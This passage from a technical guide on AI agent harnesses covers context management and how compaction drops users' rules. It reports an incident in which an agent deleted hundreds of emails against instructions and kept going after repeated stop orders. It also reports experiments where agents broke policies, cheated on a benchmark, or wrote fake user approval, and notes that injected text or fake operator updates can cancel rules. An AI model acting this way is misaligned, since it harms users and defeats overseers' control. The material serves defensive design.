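In Claude Code, a user can keep auto mode for most work and add an "ask" rule for particular commands, which prompts the user before the classifier is involved. Anthropic cautions that the rule matches the start of a command, so a rule for `git push` misses a push written in another form. It suggests a hook that inspects the whole command if the checkpoint must be firmer, and a deny rule set by the organisation for anything that must never run.

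## Choosing what the model sees at each step

Policy checks and approvals act on a tool call after the model has written it. What the model writes depends on its context, which the harness chooses at every step. The harness has to leave material out once it no longer all fits in the context window, but there are good reasons to start omitting material much earlier.

### Why long contexts cause trouble before the window is full

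The simplest reasons to limit what the model sees are cost and delay. Each request includes the whole context, providers charge by the token, and the wait before the model starts writing grows with the input. Caching reduces both. The provider keeps a processed copy of the start of the input and reuses it if the next request begins with exactly the same text. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) notes that some providers charge as little as a tenth of the usual price for cached text. But if the harness changes something early in the context, the provider must reprocess everything after it at full price.

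A longer input can also make the model's work worse, because the model becomes less able to find and use what is in its context as the context grows. Engineers call this context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* suggests two causes. First, a model relates every token to every other, so a context of n tokens involves n² pairs. Second, models train mostly on texts much shorter than their context windows.

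*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) recounts the two best-known early studies of long inputs. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the input, and worse when it was in the middle. In 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 models, and according to *The Cognitive Divergence*, all of them became less accurate as the input grew. The models in both studies are now old, and context windows of a million tokens have since become common.

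Models still do worse on long inputs, even with larger context windows. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. The typical model's average score over lengths up to a million tokens was 24.3% lower than its average over lengths up to 128,000. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7 that does not reason before answering. It also depended on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieving passages fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for learning a task from examples was still 98.3. The test exaggerates the decline of models with smaller windows, because it cut the middle out of any input that didn't fit.

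By October 2026, the strongest commercial models could reliably look up a fact in a very long input, but they still had trouble keeping track of changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 512,000 tokens. When the models had to work out the result of a long series of changes, such as coins moving between piles, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. The office agent needs the same skill if a supplier changes a delivery date six times in one thread. However, Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code and limited how long they could reason. An agent that can write a short script would probably do better.

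Other tests show a similar gap between easy and hard tasks. In GraphWalks, the model follows links through a large network written out in its context. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's scores for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 at 256,000 tokens to 68.1 at a million, and those for the newer Mythos 5 fell from 91.1 to 79.4. On an easier version that asks only for direct links, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models did well on its basic tasks but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became harder.

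Weaker models lose accuracy at much shorter lengths. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents. Their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points as the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one model lost no accuracy.

### What fills the office agent's context

Suppose the office agent calls `read_mail` once for each of four suppliers, and each call returns about 5,000 tokens of emails, including the older messages quoted beneath them. With invented but plausible figures, its context after sending the summary looks like this:

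| Contents | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, including the rule about contracts | 1,500 | 6.5% |
| Three tool definitions | 600 | 2.6% |
| The user's request | 50 | 0.2% |
| Results of four `read_mail` calls | 20,000 | 87.0% |
| The agent's own calls, including the summary | 850 | 3.7% |
| Total | 23,000 | 100% |

The emails fill the context first. Tool results also dominate coding agents' contexts, where Lindenbauer and colleagues found that they made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. The office task takes six requests to the model, one for each tool call and one for the closing message. Together, the requests contain 84,750 tokens, although the emails are only 20,000 tokens long.

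Tool definitions can take up more tokens than the emails if the company connects more servers. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes five servers, including GitHub and Slack, whose 58 tools need about 55,000 tokens of definitions. Adding those tools to the office agent would increase its first request from 2,150 tokens to 57,150. The six requests together would contain 414,750 tokens, nearly five times as many as before, even if the agent never used the new tools. Caching would make the repeated definitions cheaper, but the model would still have to pick the right tool from a much longer list.

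### Loading emails and tools only when needed

The harness can give the model references to material instead of the material itself. For example, `read_mail` could return a list of senders, subjects and message numbers, and another tool could open a single message. Claude Code does this with files. According to Anthropic, it loads the project's instruction file at the start, then searches for other files and reads them, or just their first lines, when needed.

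The agent can go back for messages it skipped, because they stay in the mailbox. But the extra calls take time, and the agent may ignore an important message if the subject line doesn't reveal its importance. References would also save little in the office task, since summarizing the week's supplier emails requires opening nearly all of them. References would help more if the user asked only about late deliveries.

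Tool search does the same for tool definitions. The developer gives the API every definition but marks most of them for deferred loading. At first, the model receives only the few tools it uses constantly and a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens. When it needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions, and the API adds the full definitions of the matches, typically three to five, to the context. The model can still find the rest in later searches, so deferring a tool does not block its use. Caching still works because the start of the context stays the same.

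In Anthropic's example with more than 50 MCP tools, tool search reduced the context used before any work began, from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. It also improved accuracy in the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The stronger model gained much less, and both are now old, so current models may gain even less.

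A search can miss a tool that has a vague name and description. Anthropic contrasts `query_db_orders`, described only as "Execute order query", with `search_customer_orders`, whose description fully explains what it returns. Anthropic also expects tool search to be of little benefit to agents with fewer than ten tools, so the office agent can load all three of its tools.

### Processing results in code and clearing old ones

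Some tool results are large, but the answer the model needs from them is small. Anthropic gives the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 expense lines enter the context, and the model has to add them up itself. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that fetches the expenses, adds them up and compares the totals with the limits. The script runs in a sandbox and pauses at each tool call while the harness runs the call and returns the result to the script. Only what the script prints enters the context, in this case two or three names.

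The harness still receives each call, so a policy check can still refuse it. On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, and accuracy on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. The model doesn't see the rows that the script discards. It can retrieve them with another script, but without seeing them it may miss a reason to do so, such as an expense in the wrong currency. This technique suits sums and filters better than the office task, where the model has to read the emails to summarise them.

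Clearing removes tool results after the model has used them. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide published by Anthropic, describes how the company's API does this. When the context passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, the API replaces the text of older tool results with a short placeholder. It keeps the three most recent tool uses, the record of every earlier call, and everything that the user and the agent wrote. Clearing takes little compute because no model has to write a summary. The office agent would still have a record of calling `send_mail`, which should keep it from emailing the summary twice.

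An agent can recover a cleared result by repeating the call if the source still exists and hasn't changed. This is easy for a local file but harder for a slow or rate-limited service, and it may be impossible for a file that a user uploaded once. Clearing also changes the early part of the context, so the provider has to reprocess all the text after the change. Developers can therefore set a minimum number of tokens to clear each time.

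### Keeping notes and dividing work among subagents

An agent can also write down what it will need later. Anthropic's memory tool lets it create, read, edit and delete files in a memory folder. The API adds an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else. The notes remain when the harness clears the context or the user starts a new session.

He tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one session, the agent read long reviews of four organisms used in ageing research and saved a note of about 3,000 tokens. In the next, it had to compare those four and four more. With the note, it read only the four new reviews, and its context peaked at 172,623 tokens. Without the note, it read all eight, and its context peaked at 333,977 tokens.

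Notes contain only what the agent chose to save, and they can go out of date. If an agent copied an injected instruction into its notes, that instruction would also reach later sessions. Notes take up context space again each time the agent reads them. Zhou and colleagues point out that stored memories compete for that space with skills, which are reusable written procedures for particular kinds of work.

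Subagents divide the context rather than shrinking it. The main agent gives a subagent a narrow task, such as reading one supplier's thread, and the subagent does it in its own context. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The main agent doesn't receive the rest, but it can ask again or read the subagent's working files if the harness has kept them. A subagent's permissions are a separate decision from its context.

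*Context Engineering*, an online guide to building agents, reports that Anthropic's research system with subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent. Several agents can also read more material than one, so separate contexts may explain only part of that gain. The benefit should be smaller for tasks that are hard to divide. For example, if two suppliers disagree about who caused a delay, one agent should probably read both threads.

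### How compaction works

Clearing leaves the user's messages and the agent's own text in place, so a long enough conversation will still fill the window. Compaction shortens everything. A typical harness does it in these steps:

1. It counts the tokens in the context before each request and compares the total with a threshold. The default in Anthropic's API is 150,000 tokens, and the minimum is 50,000.
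2. If the total is over the threshold, it pauses the task and sends the history to a model with an instruction to summarise it. Anthropic's default instruction asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc."
3. The model writes a summary, often of a few thousand tokens.
4. The harness replaces the old history with the summary. Some harnesses also keep recent material in full, and Claude Code adds the five files that the agent accessed most recently.
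5. The agent continues from there. If the context passes the threshold again, the next summary covers the previous one as well as the newer steps.

Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, write the operation as a formula. Let H be the history, p the instruction to summarise, and τ the threshold. When H is longer than τ, the harness replaces it with

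Ĥ = LLM(H ⊕ p),

where ⊕ means placing one text after the other. The system prompt and tool definitions normally stay in full because the harness sends them separately. The agent can't recover what the summary leaves out unless the harness has saved the history or the original source is still available.

A low compaction threshold keeps the context small but interrupts the agent often. In tests with the open models gpt-oss-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 16,000 tokens led to 15 compactions per run, which took up 51% and 62% of the running time, respectively. A threshold of 96,000 tokens led to two compactions per run, which took up 9% and 15%.

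A high threshold means each summary has to cover more history. Across four open models, Cim and colleagues found that summaries grew only from about 1,000 to 3,000 tokens as the history grew from 2,000 to 98,000. Asking for a very detailed summary made little difference. They propose splitting the history into blocks, summarising the blocks in parallel and joining the results. This gives the operator more control over the total length, since more blocks produce more text.

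Developers can at least tell the model what to keep. For the office agent, they might instruct it to keep every delivery date with its supplier, the messages already read, and any limits the user has set. In Anthropic's API, a custom instruction replaces the default one entirely, so it must also cover the current state of the task and the next steps.

### Clearing and compaction on the same task

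He compared the techniques on a task designed to fill the context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to read eight invented research reviews of about 41,000 tokens each in two batches of four, take notes after each batch, and write a comparison. In the run with no context management, the reviews made up 96.3% of the final context.

| Technique | Requests to the model | Largest context | Final context |
|---|---|---|---|
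| None | 5 | 335,279 | 335,279 |
| Clearing | 7 | 173,137 | 173,137 |
| Compaction | 7 | 169,164 | 5,829 |
| Clearing, compaction and memory | 13 | 169,938 | 13,749 |

Clearing and compaction each roughly halved the largest context. Clearing was set to start at 30,000 tokens but also to keep the last four results, and four reviews come to about 164,000 tokens. A rule that keeps a fixed number of results therefore can't guarantee a small context when each result is large.

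The clearing run didn't reduce the total text the model processed. The requests in He's log add up to about 1,017,000 tokens with clearing and 1,003,000 without. The clearing run needed two more requests, in which the agent recorded empty notes before writing a proper one. He doesn't explain why, and with one run per technique it may have been chance.

The table also leaves out the text that the model read to write its compaction summary. He set the trigger at 180,000 tokens, but four reviews arrived together and took the context from about 169,000 to well over 300,000. The summarising model had to read all of it, and a model with a 200,000-token window might have failed. A safer threshold leaves room for the largest set of results that could arrive in one step.

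He didn't grade the final comparisons, so the experiment shows how each technique changes the size of the context but not whether the work got better or worse.

### Masking old outputs compared with summarising them

Lindenbauer and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, did measure quality. They ran a coding agent, SWE-agent, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One version kept everything. Another used masking, which is similar to clearing, and replaced tool outputs older than the last ten turns with a placeholder. A third waited for 31 turns to accumulate, then summarised the oldest 21 and kept the last ten in full. The table gives the share of bugs fixed and the average cost per task.

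| Model | Everything kept | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

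Masking was the cheapest option in four of the five set-ups and about halved the cost in most of them. Agents using masking fixed roughly as many bugs as those using summaries, and more with the thinking version of Gemini. However, that version did best when it kept everything. Its success rate fell by 4 percentage points with masking and 9 with summaries, both statistically significant drops. It is therefore an exception to the paper's general conclusion that these methods save money without significantly reducing performance.

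Writing summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost of a task, partly because the provider could reuse little cached text. Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries, compared with 44 with masking and 50 with everything kept. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

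A combined method masked outputs from the start and summarised only after many more turns. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder 480B, it cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The result depended heavily on the settings, and the same combination cost more when it summarised earlier.

Settings don't transfer well between harnesses either. OpenHands, another coding agent, did much worse when it masked everything older than ten turns, but performed as well as with summaries when it kept 58 turns. One likely reason is that OpenHands keeps failed attempts in its history while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten turns of OpenHands contain less useful material. Coding tools also produce unusually long outputs, so masking would remove much less from a long conversation with a user.

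### How much curation capable models need

All these techniques require someone to guess what the model will need later. With a capable model and a large context window, many of those guesses can be avoided by keeping everything in context. Anthropic recommends doing "the simplest thing that works" and expects agents to need less human curation as models improve. Its experience with the game Pokémon FireRed supports that expectation. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game even with extra tools in the harness, but Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone.

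Keeping everything also avoids some harms. An agent that compares passages from several documents may need all of them at once, and clearing them would force it to reread them repeatedly. Failed attempts can be useful too. One principle that *Context Engineering* attributes to the agent company Manus is to keep errors in the context, presumably so that the agent doesn't repeat them. An unedited history also makes the best use of caching.

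But the evidence doesn't support giving up context management on long tasks. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens" and improves its work using its own notes. Its window holds one million tokens by default, so the harness must remove or compress something during a task of several million. The tests by Yen and colleagues suggest that strong models in late 2026 still had difficulty tracking changes in a very long input, even when they could find any single fact. Longer contexts also cost more and take longer to process, however capable the model is.

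The office agent's 23,000 tokens are well within what current models handle, so it makes sense to keep all the emails until the summary is done and to leave out tools the task doesn't need. If the agent handled supplier mail all month in one session, its context would need more management. Starting a new session for each week's summary, with a short file of open questions from the week before, would probably work better than repeatedly compacting the whole month.

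## What compressing the context does to the task and to its rules

Compaction lets an agent work past the limit of its context window, but it discards most of the context. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), open models compacted contexts of 100,000 tokens into summaries that averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens. The harm depends on what the agent can recover afterwards. It can reopen a file or reread an email, but an instruction that the user typed once, hours earlier, may have existed only in the discarded text.

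### Task scores with five ways of compacting

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran four models in the same harness, the open-source coding agent OpenCode, so that any differences would come from compaction, not the surrounding software. They used three benchmarks with time limits of six to ten hours. In PaperBench, the agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper in code. In ProgramBench, it has to rebuild a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has to improve a small language model by training it on one GPU.

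They first varied the threshold at which compaction starts, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times at the lowest and less than once at the highest. Both models have windows of about a million tokens, and their scores hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on PaperBench when it compacted often, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to show an effect either way, and the fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely compacted.

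They then compared five methods at the lowest threshold. The default has the working model summarise its own history. The table shows what happened to PaperBench scores under the other four:

| Change to the default | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also clear old tool outputs | little change | little change | little change |
| Also save the full history to a file | little change | little change | 0.38 → 0.24 |
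| Remove the model's reasoning before summarising | little change | 0.59 → 0.43 | little change |
| Have a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary | little change | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.18 |

No method clearly beat the default on any benchmark. A developer who tested the cheap summariser only with Opus 4.6 would have concluded that it was safe, then lost 16 points after switching to GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues could have missed modest effects, because they used only three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs per setting.

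They attribute the steady scores to the benchmarks, which suit compaction because the goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent's work stays on disk. After a compaction, the agent can read its own code to find out where it was. Compaction can work much less well on other tasks. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which an agent that compacted its input scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. The office agent's task is closer to those that suit compaction, because the suppliers' emails remain in the mailbox.

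### Which instructions the summaries leave out

The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program's code or binary, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. In this harness the summary replaces the whole history, including the user's first message, so a rule stays in the context only if the summary restates it. The masking experiments by Lindenbauer and colleagues could not have revealed this problem, because both of their methods kept the original task prompt in the context.

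On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. Each new summary is based partly on the last one, so a rule that drops out cannot return. Some of the rise probably comes from the mix of models, since Opus 4.6 lost fewer rules and also compacted less often. Its summaries lacked 0.51 rules on average and never all three. GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex's lacked 2.73, with 80% of them lacking all three. The models dropped these rules despite an explicit instruction in the summarising prompt to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

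Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people had worked with Claude Code. Before the first compaction they studied in each session, users had given 269 instructions that still applied. The next summary preserved 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
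| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The last two kinds disappeared about six times as often as the first. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without a record of what it must leave alone. The loss is also harder to repair, because a half-built feature is visible in the project's files, while a file the agent must not touch looks like any other.

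Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. They call such instructions side constraints, meaning limits or preferences about how a task is done rather than what it should achieve. They wrote 15, including "don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and placed each at the start of 50 long chats, 50 tool-using sessions and 50 research sessions. Across eight compaction set-ups, only 17% of the constraints remained after compaction.

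Results varied widely around that average. Two of the set-ups used no summarising model and kept almost nothing, while the other six averaged about 23%. With a prompt that had a heading for constraints and preferences, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in research sessions but only 6.7% in chats. The chats were hard because each joined more than a hundred separate conversations, which few real sessions resemble. In a further test on 126 naturally occurring constraints from software bug reports, no set-up kept more than 28.6%. Most of the summarising models were small, so the 81% from real Claude Code sessions is probably a better guide to strong commercial agents.

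Users can make constraints slightly more likely to survive compression. In the tool-using sessions, one open model kept 9.1% of plainly worded constraints and 22.0% of those preceded by "This is an important constraint". Constraints near the end of the context survived more often than those near the beginning, and shorter contexts lost fewer. At 10,000 tokens, about 90% of constraints survived in the tool-using sessions.

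### The deleted inbox

A missing rule does harm only when the agent reaches a step where the rule applies. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked the personal assistant OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's account, which Willison reproduces, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents. Yue typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but the agent continued until Yue physically intervened.

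Compaction is a plausible cause of the deletions, but nobody has confirmed it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and afterwards wondered whether she had missed one. An instruction lost in compaction would explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after three orders to stop.

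Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with a simulated inbox of 460 emails, the open model gpt-oss-120b and the summarising prompt that OpenClaw uses. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted user sent a neutral message such as "Continue." They continued each of 20 starting runs five times, with a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

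The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted some in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing from the summary (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions share only 20 summaries.

### Governance Decay: the same request before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more models under tighter control. Each scenario begins with a policy, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of harmless work follows, then a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the policy. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so no model has to judge the outcome. Five of the nine policies are house rules like the email one, including a spending limit and a requirement to write in English. The other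 four are safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

Seven models attempted each task three times under seven conditions, which makes 1,323 episodes. Four of the conditions matter most here:

| Condition | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|
| No policy given | 47% |
| Policy in the full context | 0% |
| Policy given, then context compacted | 30% |
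| Policy re-inserted after compaction | 0% |

Even without a policy, the models took only 47% of the forbidden actions, so the 30% rate after compaction means that compaction undid about two-thirds of the policy's effect. Violations of the house rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for the safety norms. A model can learn in training not to reveal social security numbers, but it depends on the policy for a particular company's spending limit.

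After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the policy in 59% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, and GLM-5.1 in none. Chen points out that DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no policy at all, when it had violations in 37% of episodes. But with 27 episodes per condition, the difference is between 16 violations and 10, which could easily be chance.

Chen then compared episodes by whether the policy had survived compression. For five of the models, there were no violations in the 90 episodes where the policy survived, and violations in 38% of the 315 where it was lost. An agent that has lost a rule therefore behaves much like one that never had it. A direct test on GLM-5.1 supports this conclusion: the model broke the policy 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the policy was put back into the same summary.

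In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table gives the share of runs in which the acting model broke a house rule, with 15 runs per cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the failures depend on the summarising model and not on the acting model. The evidence supports the first claim well, since GLM looked reliable only while it was reading its own summaries. The second claim goes too far, because DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude when both read the same DeepSeek summaries. An operator who assigns summaries to a cheaper model should test whether that model's summaries lose rules, as well as checking task scores.

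The 30% figure depends on how much the harness compresses the context. Chen deliberately set tight word limits. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the policy dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few real harnesses would summarise hours of work in 15 words, but the failure also occurred with standard software. When the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available memory library, was used, DeepSeek broke the policy in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%.

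People can also cause this loss on purpose by adding text to material the agent reads so that the summary is more likely to omit a rule.

### Why ordinary work shows fewer violations

Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in their own runs but could not establish it. They tracked each ProgramBench rule from one compaction to the next. Agents broke rules that were missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 of these intervals (0.6%) and rules that were present in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 missing instructions that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Violations were more frequent for missing rules and instructions, as expected, but both differences could be due to chance.

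The experiments are compatible, because Chen and Wang and colleagues arranged for the next step to conflict with the rule. In ordinary work, that conflict may never arise. Half of the missing instructions in the coding sessions never became relevant again. For example, a rule against touching the billing code doesn't matter while the remaining work is on the login page. Losing a rule is most dangerous when the task makes the forbidden action likely, as cleaning out an inbox does with deleting emails.

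Nor does a visible rule guarantee good behaviour. Of the 12 ProgramBench runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on these two programs, 10 broke a rule before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. Wang and colleagues measured the same weakness with two-option questions, in which one answer respected the constraint and the other broke it. In the tool-using sessions, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer this often:

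| What the model received | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| Full history, no constraint | 46.1% |
| Full history, constraint stated at the start | 65.1% |
| Summary of that history | 58.5% |
| Summary, with the constraint added at the end | 98.3% |

Compaction weakened the constraint, but 100,000 tokens of history had already weakened it more. For a model like this one, keeping the whole history protects a rule poorly. Restating the rule after a short summary worked far better.

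### Keeping rules through compaction

The simplest remedy is to ask for the rules in the summarising prompt, but this only partly works. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every lasting constraint, retention in the long chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one open model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

A harness can instead keep the rules where compaction doesn't touch them, such as in the system message. In Chen's test of five house rules on three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the policy was in the system message. Violations rose by 50 points when the policy was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output. The office agent's rule about contracts is therefore fairly safe in the system message. But the operator normally writes that message before the session starts, so it can't include a limit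 that the user thinks of later.

Products also differ in what they protect from compaction. Anthropic explains that after compaction, Claude Code reloads most of the material from the start of the session, including the instruction file in the project's main folder. It also reloads skills, but truncates long ones and omits the oldest if there are too many. But rules that apply only to certain folders or file types enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction summarises them along with everything else. A developer who moves a safety rule into a subfolder for tidiness may therefore expose it to summarisation without noticing.

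Re-insertion covers rules from other sources. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the harness copies each rule into a protected store and puts it back into the context word for word after every compaction. Each rule took about 47 tokens on average. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, so the re-inserted rules didn't make them overcautious.

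Wang and colleagues got a weaker result in the inbox experiment. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step. Chen's agents had to make only one decision after compaction, whereas the inbox agent kept working through hundreds of emails, and its summary could describe the task as deleting them. The inbox experiment is more like real use, but its model, gpt-oss-120b, is also weaker than most of the models Chen tested.

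Pinned rules are also vulnerable to fake updates. When Chen inserted a message that posed as an update from the operator and cancelled the pinned rule, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override only reduced them to 10%. Because the model can't reliably tell a real update from a false one, Chen proposes giving the operator a channel outside the context.

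A rule also has to be identified before it can be re-inserted. OpenClaw can restore selected sections of a project's instruction file after compaction, but this is off by default. By default, it checks its summaries for structure, unanswered requests and exact identifiers such as file names. A summary might pass all of these checks and still omit the instruction "don't action until I tell you to".

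Wang and colleagues built an extractor for rules that users state in passing. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for an instruction meant to last. If it finds one, the harness adds the instruction to a separate list and appends that list to every summary. The list contained between 90.3% and 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the kind of session, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. The extractor added at most about 13 seconds of processing for a 100,000-token history.

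The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a company handbook. This limit also helps, because it keeps an instruction injected through a supplier's email off the list. The extractor was least reliable for limits on actions, which prevent deletions, and kept 88.2% of them. It also adds rules without removing any. If the user says "don't delete anything yet" on Monday and gives permission on Tuesday, a later compaction could remove the permission and leave the prohibition. Being asked for permission again is a nuisance, but it is more serious if the user lifts a restriction for one afternoon and the extractor records the exception as permanent.

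Saving the full history to a file, as one method tested by Salle and colleagues does, preserves every rule in principle. But the agent has to open the file to recover a missing rule, and little would prompt it to do so if its compressed context doesn't indicate that a rule is missing.

### Which rules can become permissions

These remedies only keep a rule in the model's context. Where software can enforce the rule, it holds even if compaction removes it from the context. The deletion tool in the inbox experiment ran without an approval step. If the harness had required approval, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, even after losing the instruction.

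Several of the rules that Wang and colleagues wrote could move out of the context in this way, and others could not:

| Rule | Possible control outside the model |
|---|---|
| Show me each message before you send it | Approval prompt on the sending tool |
| Draft emails but never send them | Remove the sending tool |
| Don't open files in the confidential folder | File rule in the sandbox |
| Don't write my phone number into any form | Search the arguments for the number; a reworded number could get through |
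| Search the web before every answer | Hold the answer until the record contains a search; its quality remains unchecked |
| Prefer primary sources | None that is simple |
| Restate my question in your own words first | None that is simple |

All 26 violations that Salle and colleagues counted on ProgramBench after a first compaction broke the rule against internet access. A sandbox without a network connection would have prevented them, whether or not the summary mentioned the rule. The requirement to write an original program is much harder to enforce, because the agent uses the same editing tool to write code it copies from memory and code it worked out itself.

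A policy check outside the context can enforce at least two of the five house rules, although Chen describes such rules as governance that can exist only in the context. The check can compare an email's recipient with the company's domain, or a purchase with a limit of $100. Ordinary software could also check the rule about writing in English, but it would need a language detector.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that if a user writes "don't push until I review", the classifier that reviews the agent's actions in Claude Code will block a push. But the classifier reads that limit from the conversation, so if compaction removes the message, neither the agent nor the classifier will have it. For a lasting guarantee, the guide recommends an "ask" or "deny" rule in the settings.

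Suppose the office agent handles supplier mail in one session all month, and on the first day the user says, "Show me each summary before you send it." The company's policy doesn't contain this limit, and line 3 allows one email to the manager in each task. Once compression removes the user's instruction from the context, the check will let the agent send a summary the user hasn't seen. The harness could prevent this by changing line 3 from "allow" to "ask" as soon as the user gives the instruction. Under Progent's rules, this change would take effect immediately because it only makes the policy stricter.

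Permissions cannot enforce instructions such as writing in a plain tone, putting late deliveries first or comparing each date with the original order. These instructions have to stay in the context, and the best place for them is a short list that the harness re-inserts after every compaction. The user will notice if the tone slips and can ask again, but the summary will look the same if the agent stops comparing dates, and the user will learn of the omission only by checking the orders or the record of the agent's actions.

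## Recording what an agent did

A harness records an agent's run as a trace, which consists of spans. Each span describes one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and gives its start and end times, whether it succeeded, and which operation started it (its parent). Engineers first used this format to follow a request through the many servers behind a large website. It suits agents because they also work in nested steps.

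### The office agent's run, span by span

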